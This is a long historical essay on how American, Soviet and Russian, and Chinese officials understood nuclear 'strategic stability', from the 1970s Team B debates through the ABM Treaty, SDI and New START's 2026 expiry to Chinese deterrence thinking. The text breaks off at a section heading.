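In July 1977 Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, published the essay "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. The year before, he had led Team B, a group of outsiders whom the director of central intelligence had asked to challenge the official estimates of Soviet forces. Hines (1995) notes in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that the organisers deliberately picked people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

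Pipes drew on Soviet military writing, including Sokolovskii's book, and on Russian history. He found five elements in Soviet strategy: striking first, having superior numbers, attacking enemy weapons, using all the armed forces together, and defending the homeland. He thought a country which had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to wars, famine and purges would not define unacceptable damage as Americans did. In his view, Soviet leaders believed the better-prepared country could win a nuclear war and "emerge a viable society". If he was right, Moscow had signed the ABM Treaty only for tactical reasons.

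Raymond Garthoff, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year later in "Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy". He argued that Soviet political and military leaders regarded mutual deterrence as basically stable and as the best way to prevent nuclear war. He drew on the restricted journal *Military Thought* and on Soviet statements at the arms talks. Hines found, however, that Garthoff relied mainly on published material and conversations with Soviet diplomats when judging whether Moscow accepted vulnerability.

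Both kinds of source had a weakness. Officers write about winning wars because that is their job, and American officers did the same. The American war plan in use from 1963 until the mid-1970s included an option to strike first on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack, according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). A Soviet historian who read only that plan could have drawn the same conclusions about the United States that Pipes drew about the Soviet Union. Diplomats had a strong incentive to tell Garthoff what would help the negotiations. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* observed that each camp could produce any number of quotations to support its view, and that only a nuclear war could prove either of them wrong.

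### What Soviet officers said afterwards

The end of the Cold War made a less drastic check possible. From 1990 John Hines, a former American army officer and intelligence analyst, interviewed Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials in Moscow. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid for the resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Hines also used the material in his doctoral thesis, which reproduces interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven American officials.

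Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could, interviewed people alone so that they would not give a group answer, and went back to many of them over several years. He could not get into the Soviet archives for the period after 1963, so he checked the answers against one another, against lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy and against what he already knew as an analyst, which is a weak safeguard. None of the 22 was a career diplomat, so Hines heard from the people Pipes wrote about and hardly at all from the people Garthoff had talked to.

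The interviews are strong evidence against Pipes's view. In June 1968, the month Gromyko offered to discuss missile defences, Yuri Mozzhorin presented calculations to a Defence Ministry council that included the minister, Marshal Grechko. Mozzhorin ran the country's leading missile research institute, and the institute's models showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it fired first or second.

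General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, described a 1972 exercise at which Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko heard that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. The officers then gave Brezhnev a button that would launch a practice retaliation. Danilevich remembered him pale and sweating, repeatedly asking Grechko whether it was definitely only an exercise.

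These men did not think they could win, but they kept preparing. The General Staff never circulated the 1972 findings, and later models included more failed warheads so that the results would look less hopeless. The government went on stocking food and building shelters. Hines took the shelters as a sign of pessimism, since leaders who expected to destroy American missiles on the ground would have needed them less. The shelters also show that the government had not accepted the idea that its people should remain exposed.

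The interviews also count against Garthoff on that point. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines that the Soviet Union had accepted deterrence by the late 1960s. But Danilevich said that it had never regarded vulnerability as desirable and had tried to achieve superiority "just as the U.S." did. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst, said that it did not officially accept parity until after 1985.

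The officers also used the word "stability" to mean nearly the opposite of what Schelling meant by it. They thought the nuclear balance was unstable by nature, because a gain in accuracy or numbers could upset it, and that only clear superiority for one side, preferably their own, would be truly stable.

Soviet officers could still reason like American strategists about American weapons. Soviet satellite photographs showed American missile silos fairly close together with little overhead protection. Soviet tests had shown how easily a nearby explosion on the ground could disable a missile in its silo, and the General Staff assumed the Americans knew this. It concluded that the American missiles were meant for a first strike, since they would not survive a Soviet attack to be used in retaliation. Ellsberg had made the same argument in 1960 about American missiles in Europe. Soviet officers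 evidently understood that vulnerable weapons suggest an intention to strike first, but did not conclude that a country should leave its cities undefended.

The study's most disputed finding is that the arms industry, more than the armed forces, decided how many missiles the Soviet Union built. Burr and Savranskaya report that Andrew Marshall, who had commissioned the study, was not entirely convinced. Retired officers had a motive for blaming the industrialists. If the finding is right, though, both Pipes and Garthoff were wrong to infer a strategy from the size of the Soviet force.

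### The missiles themselves

Documents from the period support part of what the officers said. Vitaly Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the arms industry, kept official papers and notes that are now at the Hoover Institution. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses them to reconstruct the Soviet missile force. The two sources overlap because Hines also interviewed Kataev, but Kataev's tables of test results were not compiled to impress foreigners.

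In the late 1960s Soviet officials argued over whether to keep building cheap, exposed missiles, which were useful only if the Soviet Union fired first, or to spend the money on protecting a smaller number. Insiders called the dispute the "small civil war". Hines was told that at a meeting in 1966 a deputy defence minister objected that stronger silos would cost as much as 72 more launchers. Mozzhorin replied sarcastically that they could build even more launchers out of wood.

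Mozzhorin told Brezhnev that "only the doctrine of a guaranteed retaliatory strike" would deter an attack. At a Defence Council meeting in July 1969, four months before the arms talks opened, Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, also argued for a force that could strike second. The council agreed with him in principle, but it could not choose between two competing new missiles and ordered both.

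This is the best evidence that some Soviet leaders had arrived at something like assured destruction. Keldysh, whom Brezhnev relied on for advice about strategy, also opposed heavy spending on missile defence, so he held the same combination of views as McNamara had. But there is no known record of Keldysh arguing that defences tempt anyone to strike first, and he may simply have thought they were a waste of money.

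American analysts in the late 1970s feared that new Soviet missiles could soon destroy nearly all the Minuteman silos. They called the coming period of danger the "window of vulnerability". The fear rested partly on an estimate of the missiles' accuracy, which is usually measured as the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. American intelligence estimated this radius at 220 to 280 metres for the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, but Kataev's papers give 350 to 430 metres.

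The difference in accuracy greatly affects how many silos would survive an attack. If an attacker aimed two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and we assume for illustration that a warhead destroys a silo by landing within 300 metres, about 140 silos would survive if half the warheads landed within 250 metres of their targets, and about 460 if that radius were 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

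The Americans also overestimated how well the Soviet Union had protected its missiles. They thought Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. In 1978 American intelligence expected about 650 Soviet missiles to survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979, and that the number was falling.

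Podvig concludes that the Soviet programme was meant for retaliation and that nothing in the papers points to a planned first strike. He notes that Soviet designers had developed a guided warhead that would have made the missiles much more accurate, and that the government considered deploying it in the late 1970s but did not. The programme's money went to stronger silos, radiation-resistant electronics, and mobile missiles carried on lorries and trains.

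The papers do not show that Moscow held back to keep American silos safe. In the 1970s it put large missiles with many warheads into silos, and these are the worst kind under Schelling's theory. Podvig's explanation is that planners wanted more warheads to survive for retaliation, and that choosing several designs kept the design bureaus happy. Accuracy also kept improving, and missiles with an error radius of 220 metres entered service in 1988.

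Nikolai Detinov, who worked on arms control for the Soviet government, helps to explain why Soviet policy looked so inconsistent. In *The Big Five* (1995), he and Aleksandr Savel'yev describe the committee that settled negotiating positions. It represented the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Central Committee and the Military-Industrial Commission. These five bodies could agree on a position without sharing a theory to justify it. Like Hines's interviewees, Detinov had a stake in the events he recalled, but this description of the committee does not flatter anyone in particular.

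### Soviet doubts about retaliation

In "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long used Soviet testimony and documents to argue that Soviet leaders took American efforts to destroy their weapons very seriously and were never confident that their ability to retaliate would last. They questioned the assumption in most American discussion that both countries could retaliate and so were vulnerable to each other whether they liked it or not.

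Hines also heard even bleaker estimates. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full American attack, mainly because communications would fail. A military institute estimated 10 percent. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles, so it could have launched between 28 and 140 of them. Soviet planners could not count on launching 140, but even 28 could have destroyed dozens of American cities, so an American president would have been rash to rely on the lower estimate.

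The planners had some reason to worry. In a companion article, Long and Green found that American intelligence for finding mobile missiles and submarines was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed", according to a review published by ISSF, an online forum on security studies.

These doubts make the Soviet attachment to the ABM Treaty harder to interpret. A country that might have only a few dozen missiles left would have a strong reason to stop its enemy from building even a modest defence, so it would want the treaty just as much as a country whose leaders were convinced by Schelling.

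### What Washington believed

The historian James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that Nixon did not believe the American doctrine that the Soviet Union is said to have adopted. If the Soviet Union had adopted it, American presidents ought to have believed it first. Nixon thought that nuclear superiority was worth having, but he accepted parity because Congress would not pay for superiority and the public was tired of the Vietnam War. He defended parity in terms he privately doubted. In a later article, *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Cameron adds that Nixon never used the term "strategic stability" in his speeches about the arms talks.

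John Maurer, another historian, divides the American officials of the period into "cooperative" and "competitive" arms controllers. The cooperative group, including Gerard Smith and William Rogers, wanted to protect mutual vulnerability by limiting both ABMs and MIRVs. The competitive group, including Melvin Laird, wanted to limit Soviet strengths and keep American ones. Both groups could support the treaty, but limiting ABMs and not MIRVs suited the competitive group better.

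Competitive arms controllers then took over the vocabulary of stability. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former negotiator, published "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente", which treated large Soviet missiles as the main threat to stability. By 1980 land-based intercontinental missiles, which were vulnerable to an attack on their silos, carried about 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads but only 24 percent of American ones. Nitze and his allies nevertheless concentrated on the danger to American missiles. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, called the accurate new MX missile "conducive to stability", partly because the Soviet Union would have to spend money protecting its silos. A Soviet general later complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

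According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, secure retaliation makes further competition pointless. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green tests this theory against American policy in the 1970s. The review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* quotes him as saying that the superpowers "don't appear to have believed it". He argues that their doubts were reasonable because new technology kept changing how many weapons would survive an attack. Scott Sagan's response in *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed* gives more weight to organisations and bureaucracies. His explanation is more compatible with the possibility that leaders believed in mutual vulnerability but could not impose it on their own armed forces. It fits Nixon poorly, because he was recorded expressing doubts about mutual vulnerability.

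### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to find a defence against ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He contrasted the existing "stability through offensive threat" with "a truly lasting stability" based on defences. His government had also ordered the MX missile and a more accurate submarine missile, Trident II.

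Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied that the Americans were seeking the ability to strike first, with defences that would deprive the other side "of the ability to deliver a retaliatory strike". American scientists had made the same argument against Safeguard. In 1967 Kosygin had told the British that perfect defences would bring peace, and Reagan was now saying much the same.

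Washington also tried to loosen the treaty. In October 1985 the administration announced a "broad" interpretation, under which the United States could develop and test space-based defences that used new physical principles. The negotiators had dealt with such technologies in an agreed statement attached to the treaty. Most of the American negotiators and many senators rejected the new interpretation, and Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on it.

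SDI tested American commitment to the doctrine much more severely than Soviet commitment. For the United States, following the doctrine meant holding back despite its lead in technology, and Reagan openly rejected it. The Soviet Union could not match the American programme and had strong practical reasons to defend the treaty, so Andropov would have objected to SDI whether or not he believed in the doctrine.

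Other evidence suggests that Soviet negotiators adopted at least the vocabulary of stability in order to oppose SDI. Cameron finds that they seldom used it before 1983, preferring the slogan "equality and equal security", and took it up in earnest during the campaign against SDI. Lambeth, writing for the US Air Force in 1986, thought the outcry showed a fear that SDI would work "only too well". *Soviet debate on missile defense*, a 1987 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the Soviet elite saw the programme as one more move in a wider contest and feared it would undo past Soviet gains.

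But the concern behind the slogans was older than SDI. Mozzhorin and his colleagues had worried about an American first strike since the 1960s. Andropov's argument followed easily from that worry, and he didn't need to learn from Americans that a defence is most useful to a country that has already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles.

The Soviet record on the treaty was also mixed. The Soviet Union modernised Moscow's missile defences but stayed within the limit of 100 interceptors. It also built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of the country. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that this was a violation. The radar would have filled a gap in the warning network more cheaply than a legal site in the far north, and one radar could not defend the country. Still, the Soviet government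 took a serious risk with a treaty it considered essential to peace in order to save money.

### How far Moscow would go to stop it

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, at first refused to cut offensive missiles unless the United States accepted new limits on space weapons. His government then gradually reduced its demands. In May 1986 it asked for a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. At the Reykjavik summit that October it asked for ten years, with work on space-based defences confined to the laboratory. In 1987 it conceded that some testing could take place outside the laboratory. In September 1989 Gorbachev proposed to "set aside, for the time being, our conceptual argument" about whether space weapons were stabilising, and dropped the condition. He kept only a unilateral statement that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty might be grounds for leaving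 the new agreement on offensive arms.

Moscow may never have thought defences very dangerous. It may equally have decided that SDI would not work soon, or that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the dispute. In either case, Soviet policy followed a judgment about the American programme or the Soviet economy more closely than a fixed belief about defences.

Reykjavik also shows how little either leader valued mutual vulnerability for its own sake. Schelling's theory treats secure nuclear forces as the basis of peace, yet Reagan and Gorbachev appeared to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and then failed to agree on which SDI tests to allow.

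The negotiations on offensive weapons tested American beliefs even more clearly. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its new mobile missiles, which were hard to find and therefore likely to survive an attack. According to the American theory, this made them stabilising. The Reagan administration proposed banning them, saying they were hard to count. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that officials admitted internally that such missiles were potentially much more survivable than those in silos, and complained that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. The complaint makes sense only if the United States wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles.

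### Why the treaty lasted

Neither Pipes nor Garthoff was entirely right. Soviet leaders did not think they could win a nuclear war in any sense that mattered to them, and by 1972 they knew they could not protect their country from one. Most American leaders knew they could not protect theirs either. But accepting this vulnerability did not mean wanting to preserve it. Smith and some other American officials wanted to preserve it, and Keldysh may have, but Nixon, Reagan, Grechko and most of the Soviet General Staff did not.

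The evidence for converging interests is therefore stronger, although both countries did share the idea that the prospect of weak retaliation invites attack. Each government used this idea to judge the other's weapons, but neither applied it consistently to its own.

The treaty nevertheless remained in force for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Nobody found a way to defend a whole country against thousands of warheads, so keeping the promise meant giving up very little. Each side could see that openly breaking the treaty would free the other from it. Members of Congress who did believe in the treaty's logic controlled the money for SDI tests and could block a president who did not. Cooperative arms controllers never persuaded most of their own government, let alone the Soviet one, but they had written their ideas into a permanent treaty that any later government would have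 to break or renounce in public.

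## How American and Russian definitions diverged, 1990–2026

On 1 June 1990, at a summit in Washington, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement about the talks that would follow the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was nearly finished. The statement was the closest their governments ever came to a written common definition of strategic stability. The two sides agreed to emphasise "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike", to put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and to favour "highly survivable systems" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The statement expressed Schelling's theory, which Moscow had now endorsed.

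The United States and the Soviet Union left missile defence to separate talks in Geneva. Their statement promises "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses" but does not describe one. Gorbachev had agreed the previous autumn to set aside the argument over SDI, so the common definition covered only offensive weapons.

### From the statement to START II

The statement singles out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with MIRVs. A silo missile with many warheads is both a good first-strike weapon and a tempting target for a first strike. Suppose both sides' missiles carry ten warheads, each with an even chance of destroying a silo. One missile can send two warheads to each of five silos and destroy an average of 3.75 missiles, which carry about 37 warheads. If every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker has to use ten missiles to destroy the same 3.75, which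 leaves it worse off than before the attack.

Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, applied this reasoning in START II, which they signed in January 1993. The treaty allowed only one warhead on each land-based intercontinental missile and required Russia to eliminate its heavy missiles. Submarine missiles could keep several warheads, because an attacker could not easily find the submarines.

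The ban followed the 1990 statement closely, but Russia had to give up much more than the United States because it had long kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles. Yeltsin still had practical reasons to agree, since Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles and the factory that built the heavy ones was now in Ukraine.

The Russian parliament did not ratify START II until April 2000. It then required that the treaty take effect only if the United States ratified several agreements that upheld the ABM Treaty. The US Senate never voted on them, so START II never took effect.

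### The end of the ABM Treaty

In a June 1999 statement, the American and Russian governments called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" and promised to strengthen it (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). A month later President Bill Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to deploy a national missile defence, which Article I of the treaty banned, as soon as the technology was ready.

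Clinton and Vladimir Putin tried again in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000) opens with the need to maintain "strategic nuclear stability", which was still the narrow meaning. In the sixteenth and last paragraph (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2000), the two governments say they intend to base their offensive and defensive arms programmes on these principles.

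Eighteen months later, on 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the government from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 few members of Congress wanted to argue against a new defence. Bush had invited Putin to leave the treaty jointly, but Putin declined.

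Bush wanted a defence against a missile force small enough to stop, as McNamara had with China in 1967. The principles of June 2000 stated only an intention, so Bush broke no promise by ignoring them.

Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he signed a short treaty with Bush on cutting offensive warheads. His calm reaction suggests that he did not believe missile defences make war more likely. On 14 June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it, which left it free to keep MIRVs on land-based missiles. In March 2018, sixteen years after the withdrawal, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's answer to it. McNamara had predicted this sort of reaction, but not such a long delay.

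### A longer list of threats

Russia's conventional forces shrank sharply in the 1990s. In the spring of 1999, over Moscow's objections, NATO took in three former Soviet allies and bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks with precise conventional weapons. Russian officials came to use the term "strategic stability" to cover conventional forces, NATO's expansion and its use of precise conventional weapons, as well as nuclear weapons and missile defence. They argued that precise conventional missiles might destroy silos and command posts without a nuclear explosion, that weapons in space could blind Russia's warning satellites or intercept its missiles, and that NATO bases close to Russia shortened the time it would have to react.

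The items on this list affect one another. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. If every one hit its target, they would stop less than 3 percent of the 1,550 warheads that a later treaty allowed Russia. But if a first strike had left Russia with only a tenth of those warheads, the interceptors would stop more than a quarter of them. A Russian planner therefore has to judge the interceptors together with the weapons that might carry out the first strike, including conventional ones.

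In June 2016 Putin and President Xi Jinping of China issued a joint statement on global strategic stability, which objected to treating stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. They issued another in June 2019. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American website, reported in *China-Russia Joint Statement Reveals Disinformation on Strategic Arms* that a joint statement accused the United States of undermining stability by deploying missile defences around the world. The website replied that Moscow's Krasnoyarsk radar had violated the ABM Treaty and that its new cruise missile had violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (USC US-China Institute, 2022), issued twenty days before Russia invaded Ukraine, also opposed any further enlargement of NATO.

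The fullest version is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), dated 8 May 2025. It differs from the 1990 text in almost every respect:

| Subject | United States and Soviet Union, 1990 | Russia and China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Many warheads on one missile | Reduce them, especially on land | Not mentioned |
| Forces that can survive an attack | Give them priority | Complaint that rivals are weakening them |
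| Missile defence | Find an "appropriate relationship" with offensive arms | Rejection of an unlimited American system |
| Precise conventional weapons | Not mentioned | Might be used for a disarming first strike |
| Weapons in space | Left to the talks in Geneva | Ban them by treaty |
| Alliances near a rival's borders | Not mentioned | "Highly destabilizing" when they expand |

The longer list still includes Schelling's argument, an American theory from the 1960s that Russia and China now defend against the American government. They warn of a first strike by a country that counts on its defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike", and they call the link between offensive and defensive arms "one of the central and fundamental principles" of strategic stability. The main example of such defences in 2025 was Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, which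 is meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones.

They apply it only to other countries. The statement condemns nuclear powers for placing their weapons on allies' territory, but does not mention that Russia had done this in Belarus, or that Russia's newest land-based missiles carry multiple warheads. When Putin and Xi repeated most of the complaints in Beijing on 20 May 2026, Russia released film that it said showed troops delivering nuclear warheads to mobile launchers, in an exercise across Russia and Belarus. *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, covers both events.

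American officials have generally preferred to keep the term "strategic stability" for nuclear forces and the incentives to use them first. Negotiators can count and inspect missiles, but they can't verify that an alliance has become less threatening. The narrow meaning also suits the United States because it leaves out the conventional weapons and alliances in which America is strongest. If NATO's membership were a question of strategic stability, Moscow would have a claim to be consulted about it. Not all Americans have taken this narrow view. In a 2013 chapter, Gerson lists conventional strike weapons and missile defence among the things that affect stability, which he describes as "a widely used concept without a common understanding" (Colby and Gerson).

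Russia's interests after 1990 may explain why it returned to a broad view of stability better than they explain where that view came from. The return closely fits Russia's loss of conventional strength, but Soviet delegates had already taken the broad view at the Geneva conference on surprise attack in 1958, when Soviet armies were the larger ones in Europe. Given that earlier position, the 1990 statement is the exception, a text in American terms that Moscow accepted when it badly needed to spend less on arms.

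### Two working groups

The last attempt to deal with both meanings together began in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Presidents Joe Biden and Putin issued a three-paragraph joint statement, reproduced in Armenpress' *Russian, U.S. President issue joint statement on strategic stability*. They cited their recent extension of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. They also agreed to hold an "integrated" dialogue on strategic stability, a term they did not define.

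That September their delegations set up two working groups, one on the principles and aims of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". That phrase was broad enough to cover a conventional missile, an interceptor or a cyberattack. It was a sensible way to start talking without a shared definition, because the Russians could raise everything on their list and the Americans did not have to agree that it all belonged there.

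The groups had little time to test the approach. In December 2021 Russia published two draft treaties that would have barred NATO from admitting new members and required it to pull its forces back from Eastern Europe. The American and Russian delegations discussed them in January 2022 as part of the same dialogue. The United States rejected the ban on new members but offered to talk about missile deployments and military exercises. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the United States suspended the dialogue.

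Under the narrow definition, the NATO dispute had nothing to do with strategic stability, and the nuclear balance was about as stable in February 2022 as it had been a year earlier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine therefore gives some support to the broad definition, and to Gavin's objection that wars come from politics more than from the properties of weapons. It gives no support to Russia's claim that NATO's encroachment endangered it, because Russia was the one that attacked.

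### New START and what followed it

New START's preamble acknowledges two Russian concerns: the link between offensive and defensive arms, and the effect of conventionally armed ballistic missiles on stability. But the treaty hardly limits American missile defences. When Russia signed, it declared that the treaty could last only if those defences did not grow in a way that threatened its forces. They did, but Russia stayed in because it still wanted the limits on American warheads. In February 2023 Putin suspended inspections and data exchanges, citing American support for Ukraine, but said that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Unlike any of the agreed definitions, those limits outlasted the political relationship by several years.

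An agreed principle may have influenced a government's own forces in one case. Although START II never took effect, the United States decided in 2010 to put a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles, saying that this would make the nuclear balance more stable. It finished the work in 2014. Russia, by contrast, put multiple warheads on its new missiles. The United States gave up little, since submarines carried most of its warheads and those removed from the land-based missiles went into storage. Still, the government gave Schelling's reason for the decision, and no treaty in force required it.

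New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump never accepted, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*. The expiry left the two countries without an agreed limit on long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue at all. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

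Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had let New START lapse so that it could enlarge its deployed force (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). This is plausible because the United States has stored warheads that it could deploy, though Russia can also add warheads to its missiles. American critics of an extension argued that the United States should not be bound by the treaty's limits while China was building up so fast.

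Russia's position was not consistent. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). Three weeks later Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who had led the Russian delegation in 2021, saw no basis for resuming the dialogue on strategic stability (Vedomosti, 2026). In June he had said that resuming it depended on a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). Ryabkov's conditions are probably the better guide to policy, because Peskov's remark committed Russia to nothing and put the blame on Washington.

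On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) they commit to "maintaining strategic stability" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not define the term or set a date for the dialogue. It also does not mention a three-way treaty on nuclear cuts, which Trump has long wanted and China has always refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

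The next day Ryabkov said he saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, with or without China, though meetings of the three countries' leaders might bring such talks closer. He added that it would be rash to define stability in terms of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms were appearing (Kommersant).

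## China's idea of strategic stability and its nuclear talks with the United States

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise is still official policy. For about forty years, China also had so few long-range missiles that it would have gained nothing by attacking the United States first. American theories of stability began with the danger that two governments would frighten each other into war, while Chinese leaders worried more that a stronger country would use nuclear threats to make them give way.

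Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, edited the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* with Tong Zhao. He argues that China built its nuclear weapons mainly to resist nuclear coercion. Two American scholars, Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, came to a similar view in "China's Search for Assured Retaliation" (2010). They found that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought a few weapons would be enough, and that politics left Chinese officers little freedom to develop a more ambitious doctrine.

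### Retaliation that is possible but not certain

China settled for much less than McNamara's assured destruction. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, written at Renmin University in Beijing, Wu Riqiang calls its approach "first strike uncertainty": an attacker can never be confident of destroying every Chinese missile. Wu adds that this uncertainty has to be high enough to deter an attack. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union still felt able to threaten it with nuclear attack. In his account, Moscow and Washington began to believe that China could retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed an intermediate-range missile, the DF-3. China's own leaders did not feel confident of this ability until about ten years later.

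Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to check whether that confidence was justified. He modelled a Soviet first strike on the Chinese force of 1984, and American first strikes on the forces of 2000 and 2010. In all three cases Chinese retaliation was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. But the model can't show that the low standard worked, because the Soviet Union and the United States may have had no wish to attack China in those years anyway.

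An example with invented figures, which are not Wu's, shows the weakness of such a force. Around 2000 China had about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, each with one warhead. If an American first strike had a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one survived, and a president might well find that too risky. But if the United States then fired four interceptors at each surviving missile, and each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one warhead got through would fall to about 6 percent.

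This is why a few dozen American interceptors worry China much more than they worry Russia. Wu (2015) wrote that even a small missile defence could neutralise the Chinese deterrent. He responded to the argument that decoys would defeat the existing American system by saying that nobody could predict how good later systems would be, and that the United States refused to accept any limits on them. China also had reason to doubt American assurances, since Johnson had justified Sentinel in 1967 as a defence against Chinese missiles.

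Brad Roberts, who worked on nuclear policy in Obama's Pentagon, reports that Beijing also fears an American attack on its missiles with precise conventional weapons. If such an attack killed few people, a Chinese threat to destroy American cities in return might not be believable. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel warned that American missile defences and conventional weapons could push China either to build a larger nuclear force or to give up its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

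### A political meaning

Santoro (2022), in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, a collection of essays he edited, reports that Chinese strategists also use "strategic stability" to cover almost all of foreign policy and national security, not just nuclear forces. On this view, a relationship is stable when each country respects the other's core interests, and China's most important core interest is its claim to Taiwan. Zhao (2024) found Chinese officials increasingly clear that the two countries should repair their political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons.

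The broad meaning of strategic stability suits Beijing because it turns American arms sales to Taiwan into a question of nuclear stability. But it is more than a bargaining position, because a definition that excluded Taiwan would leave out the most likely cause of a nuclear crisis between the two countries, a war over the island.

Many Chinese experts respond to American requests for openness about nuclear forces by arguing that only powerful countries can safely be open, Lora Saalman explains in Colby and Gerson's volume. A small force survives partly by hiding, and publishing its numbers and locations would help an attacker find it. American strategists said something similar about submarines in the 1950s, though they were willing to publish how many they had. Saalman also notes that the US government applied the term "strategic stability" to China in its 2010 nuclear review without defining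 it, and that Chinese experts interpreted it in light of their own suspicions.

Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes how each country came to see the other as aggressive. Chinese analysts judge a country by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it plans to win a nuclear war. The United States looks aggressive by both standards because it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and wants to be able to limit damage to itself. American analysts expect any nuclear power to use its weapons for coercion, and they fear that China would threaten to use them if it were losing a conventional war. They have little faith in China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because Beijing could quickly break it.

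Chinese and Western experts have different concerns even when they discuss the same missiles. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, observed that Chinese scholars generally stress that safer Chinese weapons are good for stability, whereas most Western scholars ask how a crisis might escalate.

### Whether to acknowledge mutual vulnerability

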